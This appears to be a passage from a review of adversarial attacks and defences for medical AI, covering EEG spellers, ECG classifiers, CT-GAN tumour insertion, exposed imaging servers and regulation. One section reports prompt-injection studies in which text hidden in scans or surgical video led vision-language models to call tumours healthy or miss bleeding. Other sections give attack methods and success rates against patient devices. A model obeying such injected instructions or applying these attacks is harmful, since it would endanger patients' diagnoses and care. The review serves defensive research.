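If most of a model's weights come from a public encoder that the developer left unchanged, calling the model black-box because its final weights are secret is misleading. The secret part may be a few hundred weights, and an attacker with a few minutes of labelled EEG can train a substitute for them that is good enough to push the model's accuracy below chance. A developer should test such a system as if the attacker had all the weights.

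A retrained encoder is harder to classify because Cong and colleagues' results range from 3 to 60 points. An outsider can't tell where a given product falls in that range, but its developer has both the public encoder and the private model, and can find out by designing attacks on the first and running them on the second. The developer can also calculate how closely the two models' gradients align, which Demontis and colleagues use as a guide to how well attacks transfer.

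"Black-box" still fairly describes a model if outsiders can't collect enough outputs to train a copy, and if the developer either started from private or random weights or changed a public model so much that attacks designed on the original no longer work. Bortsova and colleagues' small tissue-slide models, trained from random weights, came close to this. The description can become inaccurate even if the product doesn't change, for example if another group releases an encoder trained on similar data.

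The number of systems that share an encoder also matters. Exploiting one company's private weights lets an attacker target that company's product, whereas a method developed on a popular public encoder can be tried on every product built from it, with only a few labelled examples needed for each new task.

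## Whether attackers can reach the data, and what simpler methods they have

Cong and colleagues, like Zhang and Wu before them, added their perturbations to stored recordings, as if an attacker had already placed a malicious module between a BCI's preprocessing and its classifier. Their results show how much damage an attacker could do with that access, but not how hard it is to get or whether the attack would work in real time.

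### Why live signals are harder to attack than stored scans

An archived scan doesn't change while an attacker works on it, but a live EEG or ECG arrives one sample at a time. Wu and colleagues judge attacks on brain-computer interfaces against four practical constraints. An ordinary gradient attack needs the whole stretch of signal before it can alter the first sample. It also needs a new perturbation for each stretch, with a different waveform for each electrode, and requires the attacker to know exactly when the stretch begins.

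Filters also hinder an attacker who can reach only the electrodes or the cable. An attacker who knows which frequencies the device keeps can confine the perturbation to them, and these frequencies often follow published conventions. But this attacker still has fewer ways to alter the signal than one who can change it after preprocessing.

### One perturbation for every input

An attacker can do all the computing in advance by preparing a universal perturbation δ, as Koga and Takemoto did:

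$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x+\delta) \ne C(x) \ \text{for most } x$$

Here C(x) is the class that the model assigns to input x, and the first condition keeps the change to every pixel or sample within the perturbation budget. The fooling rate is the share of inputs for which the class changes. Since δ doesn't depend on the input, the attacker doesn't need to see the signal in advance. They still have to deal with timing and filters on a live signal, but they can add the same pattern to every file when the images are stored.

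Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, computed such perturbations using both the target's weights and its training images. Their method starts with no change and goes through the images in random order. For each image, it adds a small FGSM step to the shared perturbation, which it keeps within the budget. They tested seven network architectures on skin photographs, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section:

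| Images | Largest change, out of 255 brightness levels | Fooling rate, lowest to highest | Random pattern of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | About 9 | 83–90% | 4–15% |
| Retinal OCT | About 15 | 72–75% | 2–5% |
| Chest X-rays | About 10 | 49–80% | 2–7% |

The two lowest X-ray figures were both near 50% because the perturbation made the networks give almost every image the same label, and half of the images already had that label. Hirano and colleagues describe the changes as almost imperceptible, but Bortsova and colleagues could faintly see changes of about 2.5 levels on X-rays, so a radiologist might notice some of Hirano's changes.

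Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, still used the target's weights but replaced the medical images with 100,000 everyday photographs. On one common architecture, the fooling rate was about 80% for skin photographs and 50% for X-rays, using perturbations of about the same relative size as before. For OCT it was 40% to 60%, with a larger perturbation. When the aim was to force one particular diagnosis, the everyday photographs usually worked about as well as medical images, with success rates above 90%. Among the exceptions, attempts to force a diagnosis of melanoma on one architecture succeeded only about 10% of the time.

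Keeping patients' images private therefore offers little protection once attackers have the weights. Minagi and colleagues suspected that the vulnerability came partly from pre-training on everyday photographs, so they also trained models from random weights. This weakened the attack but did not stop it. Accuracy did not fall on X-rays or OCT, but on skin photographs it was 79%, compared with 88% for the pre-trained model.

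Koga and Takemoto's universal attack needed medical images and up to a million queries, but not the model's weights. None of the three studies shows that an attacker could make a universal perturbation work without weights, medical images or queries.

### Making a speller type the wrong letter

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, used the same idea to attack two types of BCI speller, which let people who cannot move or speak type by looking at letters on a screen. In a P300 speller, the rows and columns of a grid flash in turn. The brain responds when the row or column containing the user's chosen letter flashes, and the speller types the letter where that row and column cross. In a steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP) speller, every character flickers at its own rate, here between 8 and 15.8 times a second. Activity in the visual part of the brain follows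 the flicker of the character the user is watching, and the speller detects that rhythm in the EEG.

For the P300 speller, the researchers used the classifier's weights and the user's training recordings to compute one short waveform that makes an ordinary response look like a response to the letter the user wants. The attacker adds it whenever the row or column containing the attacker's preferred letter flashes. For the SSVEP speller, they computed a separate waveform for each character from 40 of the user's recordings. All the waveforms had less than a hundredth of the signal's power.

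The table gives average results in per cent of characters. In the rows marked "transferred", the researchers designed the waveform on one kind of classifier and used it against another:

| Speller and users | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Attacker's choice typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P300, two volunteers | 92 | 4 | 93 |
| P300, eight patients with ALS | 96 | 30 | 55 |
| P300, same patients, transferred | 94 | 41 | 38 |
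| SSVEP, eight volunteers | 87 | 22 | 80 |
| SSVEP, same volunteers, transferred | 90 | 5 | 97 |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Among the patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, the attacker's choice appeared 100% of the time for one person and 3% for another.

The P300 attack lost about a third of its success on an unfamiliar classifier, while the SSVEP attack did better on the unfamiliar one. The SSVEP result makes sense because neither of that speller's classifiers has secret weights in the usual sense. The basic method compares each stretch of EEG with sine waves at the 40 flicker rates and picks the best match, so an attacker who knows the rates already has most of the information they need. SSVEP waveforms also usually worked on other people, but P300 waveforms almost never did, so a P300 attacker needs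 recordings from the victim.

Timing also separates the two designs. A short delay ruined the P300 attack, which means the attacker has to know when each row and column flashes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding this information might protect users better. The SSVEP attack tolerated delays fairly well, probably because of how the speller matches frequencies. It compares the signal with a sine and a cosine at each rate f, and

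$$a\sin(2\pi f t) + b\cos(2\pi f t) = A\sin(2\pi f t + \varphi)$$

so some combination of the two fits a wave that starts at any moment.

The researchers added their waveforms to stored recordings and did not try to get them into a working headset. An ordinary user would also notice the wrong letters and stop typing. But a patient with no other way to communicate might be unable to tell anyone about the errors, and doctors could conclude that the patient was no longer responding.

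### Attacks on BCIs with simple waves and pictures

An attacker may not need to compute a waveform if an SSVEP speller detects only a rhythm. Bian, Meng and Wu (2022), in *SSVEP-based brain-computer interfaces are vulnerable to square wave attacks*, used a square wave, a signal that alternates between two levels. A square wave at rate f is a sum of sine waves at f, 3f, 5f and so on, which resembles the brain's response to a character flickering at that rate. In principle, the attacker needs no gradient or weights, only each character's flicker rate, which anyone who can film the screen can measure.

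Simple waves may have to be stronger to be as effective as computed ones, though. As a control, Zhang and colleagues added sine waves at randomly chosen flicker rates, with about the same power as their computed waveforms. The sine waves lowered the SSVEP speller's average accuracy from 87% to 68%, while the computed waveforms lowered it to 22%. The sine waves were not chosen to produce a particular letter, so this result probably understates what a deliberately chosen wave could do.

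Poisoning avoids even more of the practical problems. Wu and colleagues describe an attack in which someone adds narrow, regularly repeated pulses to some of the EEG training data, so that the model learns to associate the pulses with one class. Adding the pulses to a later recording then makes the model predict that class, whatever the signal contains and whenever it starts. In 2021, they considered this the most practical attack on BCIs so far. The attacker doesn't need the weights, but has to tamper with both the training data and the recordings made during use.

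An attacker who controls only the screen could try to change the brain signal itself. The electrodes would then record a real brain response, with no added signal to filter out or detect. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019) reviews experiments with misleading stimuli, in which researchers showed people chosen images, in one case too briefly to notice, and recorded their responses. In one experiment, P300 responses revealed private information about the participants. Revealing what someone recognises is a different goal from making a model misread them, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether pictures could steer a wheelchair.

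### An attack on a live heart signal

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues tested whether a perturbation would still work outside a computer. They attacked a network that sorts single heartbeats into normal beats, several kinds of irregular beat and beats it cannot classify. With full access to the network, they designed short perturbations meant to make it classify any heartbeat as a chosen irregular type. To make the perturbations robust, they optimised them over many heartbeats and starting positions, and penalised frequencies that the ECG filter would remove. They also had to limit the perturbations' height, because a large bump could make the software count an extra heartbeat.

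On stored heartbeats, the two perturbations succeeded 65% and 56% of the time. The researchers then injected them into the wired signal from a healthy volunteer's chest electrode. They ran ten two-minute trials for each perturbation, with 40 injections per trial. On average, one perturbation produced about five extra false irregular beats per trial and the other about three, so only 8% to 12% of the injections succeeded.

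Even five extra beats may not change a diagnosis, because the network already labelled nearly 12 of the volunteer's 150 or so normal beats as irregular without any attack. The perturbations were also large, reaching 19% and 40% of a beat's full height, and Ono and colleagues concede that a specialist who saw the trace would probably become suspicious.

The researchers did not test an attacker without the weights, but expected one to do worse. They concluded that the most plausible attacker is a member of hospital staff who can handle the device and has inside knowledge of the model. An attack that barely works with the weights may fail without them, so the weights may matter more here than they do for stored images. That conclusion is based on only one volunteer and one home-made diagnostic system, and the researchers expected better timing and signal generation to improve the attack.

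### Altered CT scans that also mislead radiologists

An attacker who can alter a stored scan can also change the tissue it shows. *CT-GAN* describes two generative networks trained on a public collection of 888 lung scans. One fills a small missing block of a scan with tissue that contains a tumour, and the other fills it with healthy tissue. During training, each competes with a separate network that tries to tell its output from real tissue. The trained system can add or remove signs of lung cancer automatically, without using anything from the diagnostic model it is meant to fool.

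Three radiologists, with two to seven years' experience, each read 80 scans without knowing about the attack. Of these scans, 30 had cancer added, 30 had cancer removed and 20 were unaltered. The radiologists were then told about the attack and read 20 more scans, half of them altered.

| | Added cancers diagnosed as real | Removed cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists unaware of the attack | 99% | 94% |
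| Radiologists warned about the attack | 60% | 87% |

The warning helped with added tumours but hardly with removed ones, because a removal leaves no suspicious object to examine. The warned radiologists also mistook some real cancers for fakes.

The researchers gave the same scans to a model that had won a $1 million competition for detecting lung cancer. They report that every altered patient fooled it, but their detailed results show that it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed. By either count, the attack worked almost as well as a good white-box attack might, without using the model's weights or querying it.

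The researchers also tried a cruder method, automatically pasting real tumours into ten healthy scans, but it failed. One radiologist recognised all ten as fakes, and wrongly called three of ten genuine scans fake as well. This radiologist knew that some of the scans were fake, so the fair comparison is with the warned radiologists, who accepted 60% of CT-GAN's additions. The researchers instead compare the result with CT-GAN's almost perfect record. CT-GAN still did much better on the fair comparison, which means that an attacker needs considerable skill to get past an alert radiologist, even if the attack requires no knowledge of the model.

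These results suggest that the model's weights are not the main thing to protect. An altered tumour misleads both the model and the radiologist who could otherwise have overruled it. However, the alteration changes the medical content of the scan, so a second scan or a biopsy could expose it. The trial also used scans from the same public collection as the training data, and the networks might have performed worse on scans from other machines.

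The group also tested how hard the scans were to reach. With the hospital's permission, they entered a radiology department at night, after cleaners had opened the doors, and attached a hidden device in 30 seconds. The device captured the scan of their medical dummy. The hospital's network sent the images in readable form. Within ten minutes, they also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members. The supplier of the hospital's image archive, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

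A scanner could attach a digital signature to each image, and the signature would no longer match if anyone changed a pixel. This would expose both altered tumours and adversarial perturbations, regardless of what the attacker knew about the model. The standard format for medical images already supports signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital archive use them.

### Instructions hidden in images

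Unlike ordinary image classifiers, vision-language models may follow instructions written inside an image. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places an instruction in the material the model reads so that the model obeys it instead of the user. The attacker doesn't need gradients or a copy of the model, only a reason to think that such a model will read the image.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. They asked four general-purpose models to describe each image and hid an instruction to report the organ as healthy. They placed the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it. Some of the instructions in images were large and clear, while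 others were tiny or almost the same colour as the background. They ran 594 attacks in all.

| Model | Tumours missed without injection | Tumours missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The hidden text worked about as well as the obvious text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but the two Claude models missed fewer tumours when the text was faint. Clusmann and colleagues tried adding an instruction to behave ethically, and having a second copy of the model check the first answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly improved, and the ethical instruction lowered the attack's success rate against it from 65% to 28%.

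All 18 images showed cancer, so the study tested only whether an attacker could hide disease. The models were also general assistants that missed many tumours even without an attack, which would make them poor diagnostic tools.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 short surgical videos and eight tasks, such as finding a forgotten sponge or recognising bleeding. Misleading text shown throughout the video lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, from 80% to 50%, and that of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 22%. A false label could make the models miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. Text that appeared only briefly lowered accuracy less.

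Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and the difference between the two Gemini versions suggests that newer models may be more resistant. An attacker would still need access to the video or scan before the model processes it. For surgical video, this probably means breaking into the connection between the camera and the model. For a scan, access could be much easier, because hospitals routinely accept images that patients bring on discs from other clinics.

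### Imaging servers on the open internet

Attackers may be able to reach medical images without entering a hospital. Scanners, archives and workstations exchange images using a standard called DICOM, and some DICOM servers accept connections from anyone on the internet. In 2020 the security company CybelAngel found more than 45 million freely accessible image files, according to BetaNews' *Millions of medical images openly available online*. Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, counted 43.5 million exposed health records and 16.1 million sets of personal details in 111 countries.

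The latest studies count servers instead of images, partly because opening patients' files without permission raises ethical problems. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026 for *Is That Really My X-Ray?*. Removing false matches, including decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, cut the apparent number of servers by 39%. Other recent counts come from Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, and from Huq and Alves, who used a search engine for connected devices in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*. AuntMinnie's *Unprotected image servers remain a global problem* gives earlier figures for comparison, from 2014 and 2016.

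| Date | Source | Servers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | AuntMinnie | 2,774 | Unprotected addresses, 719 of them fully open |
| 2016 | AuntMinnie | 2,773 | Unprotected addresses, 804 of them fully open |
| October 2025 | Brüggemann and colleagues | 1,780 | Imaging services with flaws in how they check users |
| November–December 2025 | Huq and Alves | 3,627 | Servers visible to a device search engine |
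| January 2026 | Yaben and colleagues | 3,979 | Servers that accept unidentified users, without decoys |

The counts used different methods, so they don't show a reliable trend, but the problem persists. None of the servers that Yaben and colleagues counted used encryption, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months. Warning the owners led to only modest improvements.

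An attacker who can reach an open server may still be unable to mislead an AI model. DICOM includes a command for storing files, so a server without access controls might accept a false scan from a stranger. Yaben and colleagues tested only whether servers accepted a connection and answered a simple check, and did not try to upload or change anything. Their counts also don't show how many of these servers supply images to an AI tool. Even an attacker who can add a false file might not be able to replace a particular patient's scan before the model reads it.

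Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy imaging server for nine months to find out who was looking for such servers. It received 3,425 imaging requests from 1,283 addresses. All but about ten either checked whether the server was working or searched for patient records. Many came from companies that scan the whole internet. The decoy gave only fixed replies, so a visitor who wanted to alter a scan would soon have found nothing to alter. Yaben and colleagues also found that most visitors to their decoys never tried to take data, and suspect that skilled attackers recognised the decoys. The visits show that people look for imaging servers, but not that anyone uses them to change diagnoses.

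### The security of brain-signal devices

The evidence on BCIs mainly describes possible threats. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) warn in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that security research on neurotechnology lags well behind the devices, some of which have already reached consumers. They list weak points in wireless links, cloud services, the models and the supply chain. An attacker might replace a device's built-in software in the factory, during shipping or through a routine update, and the change could survive a factory reset. Many of their examples come from other electronics, such as a widely used type of access card with a backdoor in its chip. They do not measure how many BCIs have similar flaws.

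Malicious software inside a headset would give an attacker the access that the EEG experiments assume. It could alter the signal after filtering, and in a speller that controls its own screen, it could also obtain the exact time of each letter's flash. If the device stores its model, the same software might be able to copy the weights, so a single break-in could provide both access to the data and knowledge of the weights. Bagley and colleagues recommend that devices accept only software signed by the manufacturer, and that each device carry a unique digital credential to prove it is genuine.

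## Whether keeping the weights secret protects patients and users

Most companies that sell medical AI already keep their weights secret, but an attacker can often attack a system without them by building a surrogate model. Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers to withhold information that would help someone build a good surrogate. This includes the architecture, whether training started from ImageNet weights, the names of any public datasets, and details of the patients, scanners and imaging protocols behind the training data. They say developers should still publish how they tested a system and describe the test data, because outsiders would otherwise find it harder to check that the system is safe and accurate.

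Bortsova and colleagues recommend using fewer standard components only alongside explicit defences, and only if this doesn't greatly slow development. This advice is for clinical systems whose users might gain from changing the output and could alter the input without anyone noticing. They published the code and trained models from their own experiments, which no clinic relies on.

### What hiding the design gains and costs

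Hiding a design choice helps only if the attacker guesses it wrongly, and most attackers would correctly assume that the model was pre-trained. A developer could instead train the model starting from random weights, but this would help only partly: the retinal models' AUC under attack was 0.63 when the surrogate was wrongly pre-trained, compared with 0.44 when it matched. An attacker could also train both kinds of surrogate and look for one perturbation that causes errors in both, though Bortsova and colleagues did not test this.

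How much accuracy a model loses without pre-training depends on the task. With the smallest training sets, the retinal models lost the most. Given one diseased and one healthy eye, a retinal model without pre-training would rank the healthy eye as more likely to be diseased 39% of the time, compared with 12% with pre-training. The X-ray models lost much less accuracy, and the tissue-slide models lost none.

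A rough calculation shows how common attacks would have to be to justify such a loss. Suppose a share p of retinal images is under attack by someone with a well-matched surrogate, and average the AUCs accordingly. With the larger training set, random initialization comes out ahead only if

$$0.86(1-p) + 0.44p > 0.94(1-p) + 0.00p$$

which requires p to be above 15%. With the small training set, p would have to exceed 36%. Averaging AUCs is crude, and it treats an error caused by an attacker as no worse than any other. Even so, attacks would have to be very common, or their consequences very serious, for this trade to help patients with eye disease.

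Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. If a company doesn't name its training data, a hospital can't tell whether patients in a published test were also in the training set, which would inflate the results. The hospital also can't tell whether the developer left out patients like those it treats. Publishing the evaluation solves only part of this problem. Lin and colleagues found that many companies already disclose little about their training data.

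Secrecy also stops helping once an attacker has a surrogate model close to the target. Cong and colleagues needed only a public encoder and a few labelled recordings to mislead private EEG models. A developer can't make a leaked design secret again, which is the practical point of Kerckhoffs's principle.

### Which attacker each defence stops

Hiding the design mainly hinders outsiders. Other defences work against different attackers:

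| Defence | Attacker it hinders | Attacker who can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights and design | An outsider who has to guess how the developer built the model | An insider, a thief, or someone with a close surrogate |
| Adversarial training | Anyone who makes small changes like those used in training, with or without the weights | Someone who makes a larger or different change, such as adding a false tumour |
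| Detection of altered inputs | Someone who doesn't know about the detector | Someone who designs the attack to pass it |
| Query limits and monitoring | Someone who refines each input by querying the target | Someone who relies on transfer or owns a copy of the device |
| Digital signatures on scans | Anyone who alters a file after the scanner has signed it | Someone who interferes before the scanner signs it |

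Only adversarial training makes the model itself harder to mislead.

### Adversarial training on heart and brain signals

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. The usual formula has two nested steps:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner step searches for the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that most increases the model's error on recording x. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average error on these altered recordings. The developer then has to compute new perturbations for the new weights, so the method takes much longer than ordinary training. It also prepares the model only for the kinds of perturbation that the inner search can find.

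*Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compares adversarial distillation training with several other methods on a 13-layer network that sorts heart traces into four classes. The main attack computes a PGD perturbation and then smooths it to remove unnatural jagged edges. The adversarial training gave equal weight to altered and unaltered traces.

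They tested each defence in two ways. In one test, they designed the attack on an undefended network and transferred it to the defended one. This attacker lacks the defended weights but has an excellent surrogate, with the same architecture and training data. In the other test, the attacker had the defended network's own weights. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent:

| Defence | Attack transferred from an undefended network | Attack using the defended network's weights |
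|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 43 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 77 | 42 |
| Defensive distillation | 77 | 51 |
| Penalty on unstable outputs | 84 | 73 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 80 |
| Adversarial training with distillation | 86 | 83 |

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's confidence values instead of on the plain labels. It kept 77% accuracy against the transferred attack, but an attacker with the weights could reduce that to 51%. A company that tested only the transferred attack might therefore have been satisfied with a weak defence. Adversarial training lost only about five points between the two tests. In these experiments, keeping the weights secret made a large difference to distillation but only a small one to adversarial training, the stronger defence.

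Adversarial training also did not visibly reduce accuracy on unaltered traces. The losses Shao and colleagues report imply that all the networks, defended or not, were about 86% to 87% accurate on these traces. However, they trained the hardened networks on the same kind of attack they used in the test, so a different white-box attack might lower accuracy more. Ordinary PGD, without the smoothing, left the adversarially trained network at 79% accuracy.

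The evidence on label-only attacks is much more limited. Shao and colleagues ran Lam and colleagues' boundary attack on undefended networks, producing 250 to 300 traces per network. The defended networks classified 88% to 92% of these traces correctly. A boundary attack stops just past the point where the target network's classification changes, so a slightly different network may well classify the trace correctly. Shao and colleagues did not test the traces on a new undefended network.

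They also did not run the attack directly on the defended networks, reasoning that it always ends with a trace that its target misclassifies. That is true when the search succeeds, but they could have measured how many queries the attack took and how much it had to change the trace. So it is still unclear how well adversarial training protects an ECG model from someone who can query it thousands of times.

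Researchers have also adapted adversarial training to EEG. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) describes a method that aligns the recordings to reduce the differences between them, then applies adversarial training. According to *SAFE* (2026), a paper on private and secure BCIs, the method aims to improve accuracy on both altered and unaltered signals.

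Some EEG studies don't test attackers who lack the model's weights. *Adversarial training for the adversarial robustness* compared five versions of adversarial training on three datasets, using three white-box attacks. The plain version looked promising, but extra terms borrowed from image research did not carry over well to EEG. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* leaves both black-box attacks and adversarial training to future work. Its network reportedly reached 100% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1, higher than its 88% on unaltered signals, so these figures are poor evidence of robustness.

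A defence against white-box attacks may not stop black-box attacks. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training was much less successful against black-box attacks than white-box ones. By the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend, this result suggests that the white-box attack was too weak or that the training had hidden the gradient. Shao and colleagues found the reverse on ECGs, where the defence worked better against black-box attacks.

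*Beware the Black-Box* reached a similar conclusion about nine defences for image models. On each of its two datasets, seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25% against a black-box attacker who adapted to them. None gave significant protection without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The paper warns that testing only with white-box attacks can be very misleading.

### An ECG network with no gradient to follow

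Another approach is to build a network with no usable gradient. Yang, Yang and colleagues, in *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, used networks whose hidden units can each output only one of two values. A tiny change to the heart trace usually leaves all these values the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary training needs gradients too, so they instead made small changes to randomly chosen weights and looked for changes that reduced the error. They trained 100 such networks and took a majority vote.

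Yang and colleagues attacked networks of this design with HopSkipJump, the label-only black-box method that Nemoto and colleagues also applied to ECGs, and found heartbeats that fooled them. Anyone with the weights could run the same search on a private copy. So although Shao and colleagues describe the design as immune to traditional white-box attacks, because those mainly follow the gradient, these networks can't be immune to an attacker who has the weights.

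The attack had to change the signal more against this design than against an ordinary convolutional network. The average distance from the original heartbeat was 0.27 and 0.25 for the design's two versions, compared with 0.16 for the convolutional network. Yang and colleagues argue that larger changes are easier to notice, and they show one altered heartbeat with clearly visible spikes. On one of the two datasets, though, the attack needed no larger change against one version than against the convolutional network. On that dataset the design was also only 91% to 93% accurate on unaltered heartbeats, compared with 99.6% for the convolutional network, so it made about twenty times as many errors.

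*Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks* tested a group of networks of this type against white-box PGD, using everyday photographs. The networks kept 31% accuracy, while similar groups of other networks fell to nearly 0%. With two classes, 31% is worse than guessing. The missing gradient made the attack harder but did not prevent it, as with the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

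### Detecting altered signals

A detector checks each input before or after the model classifies it and flags any that look manipulated. Signs might be that the model is unusually uncertain or relies on unexpected parts of the input. Bortsova and colleagues consider such checks useful but warn that an attacker who knows about them can easily evade them.

Researchers first tested detectors on EEG classifiers in 2022, using two datasets and three convolutional networks. The detectors recognised both white-box and black-box attacks, but white-box attacks were easier to detect. An attacker without the weights may therefore do less damage but also be harder to catch. According to *SAFE*, Gunawardena and others combined detection with adversarial training for BCIs and improved resistance to black-box attacks.

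False alarms limit how useful a detector can be when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal recordings, and that one recording in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million recordings, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its warnings would be real. A hospital could have someone reread each flagged scan, but that would be a lot of work. In a BCI that classifies one epoch a second, the same detector would interrupt the user with about 36 false alarms an hour.

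### Limiting and monitoring queries

A limit on queries hinders some attackers much more than others. If a cloud service allowed each account 100 queries a day, the boundary attack that Lam and colleagues used would need about 316 days to alter each ECG. Building Zhang and Wu's surrogate model for imagined movements would take 46 days, but the attacker would have to do it only once.

A fixed limit on daily queries also becomes less effective as attacks improve. Jiang and colleagues halved the number of queries needed for a comparable attack on P300 signals, which at 100 queries a day would shorten the attack from about 62 days to 30. A busy hospital might need to send more than 100 scans a day in normal use, and a limit high enough to allow that could also give a dishonest employee enough queries for an attack.

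An operator who examines the queries as well as counting them has more evidence of an attack. Someone training a surrogate doesn't send near-copies of one recording, as a label-only attacker does, but the inputs may still look unusual. A simple check that each input was an X-ray would probably have rejected the everyday photographs that Shen and colleagues used to copy a chest X-ray model. An attacker could pass that check with real X-rays, but in Shen and colleagues' tests these produced a worse copy than the photographs did.

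Services can also withhold the confidence scores and return only a label. This rules out score-based attacks but not label-only ones. Doctors may also want the scores to judge how certain the model is.

### How one developer's defence can help attacks on others

Adversarial training protects the model that receives it, but the hardened model can also be a better surrogate for attacking other models. *Defense That Attacks* measured this on everyday photographs. The researchers took four network designs as surrogates, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and attacked eight larger designs, also in both versions. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. The table shows how often the targets still classified the altered photographs correctly:

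| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33% | 48% |
| Adversarially trained | 27% | 13% |

Hardened surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by only a further six points, but that of hardened targets by a further 35. The main danger is therefore to other developers who have used the same defence. The study may overstate that danger, because all its hardened networks were trained the same way, while separate companies would probably make different choices. Its perturbations were also about six times as large as those Bortsova and colleagues used on medical images.

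The finding also casts some doubt on Shao and colleagues' ECG results. They transferred attacks only from undefended surrogates, which were the weakest choice against a hardened target in *Defense That Attacks*. An attacker who trained a hardened ECG surrogate might reduce accuracy below the 86% that Shao and colleagues reported.

A company that keeps its hardened weights private avoids giving attackers a surrogate they could use against its competitors' models. The benefit is small if attackers can train their own. *Defense That Attacks* released all of its hardened image models, and someone could use public ECG collections to train and release similar models for heart traces.

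### What regulators ask of manufacturers

Of the main official documents, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is the most explicit about what an attacker knows. It distinguishes white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers and describes defences against them. But it is a voluntary reference for people who build and assess AI systems, and it does not specify which of these attackers a medical device must withstand.

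In the United States, a law in force since 2023 requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security flaws, and to give the FDA a list of the device's software components. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity, finalised in 2023 and revised in 2025, also recommends submitting a threat model. The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay the data that cross it, but leaves them to decide whether the attacker also has the model's weights.

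The FDA's separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, lists inputs designed to deceive a model, stolen models, and poisoned training data among the threats to consider. It does not specify how much the attacker knows about the model either. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it may have to justify another approach.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The protection has to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the manufacturer again decides how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. The phrase "unauthorised third parties"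 also fits medical fraud poorly, because the most likely attacker may be a doctor who is authorised to use the system.

These requirements cover AI medical devices that need an independent safety assessment under EU device law, but they do not apply yet. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for these devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. Existing EU rules for medical devices already require manufacturers to consider information security, but do not mention adversarial examples.

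The AI Act's approach to disclosure is close to what Bortsova and colleagues recommend. Manufacturers must document the model's design and training data for the authorities, who must keep trade secrets confidential. Manufacturers must also tell hospitals what level of robustness they tested. A hospital would still need to ask which attacker the test assumed, because the maker of Shao and colleagues' distilled ECG network could truthfully have reported either 77% or 51% accuracy under attack, depending on the attacker.
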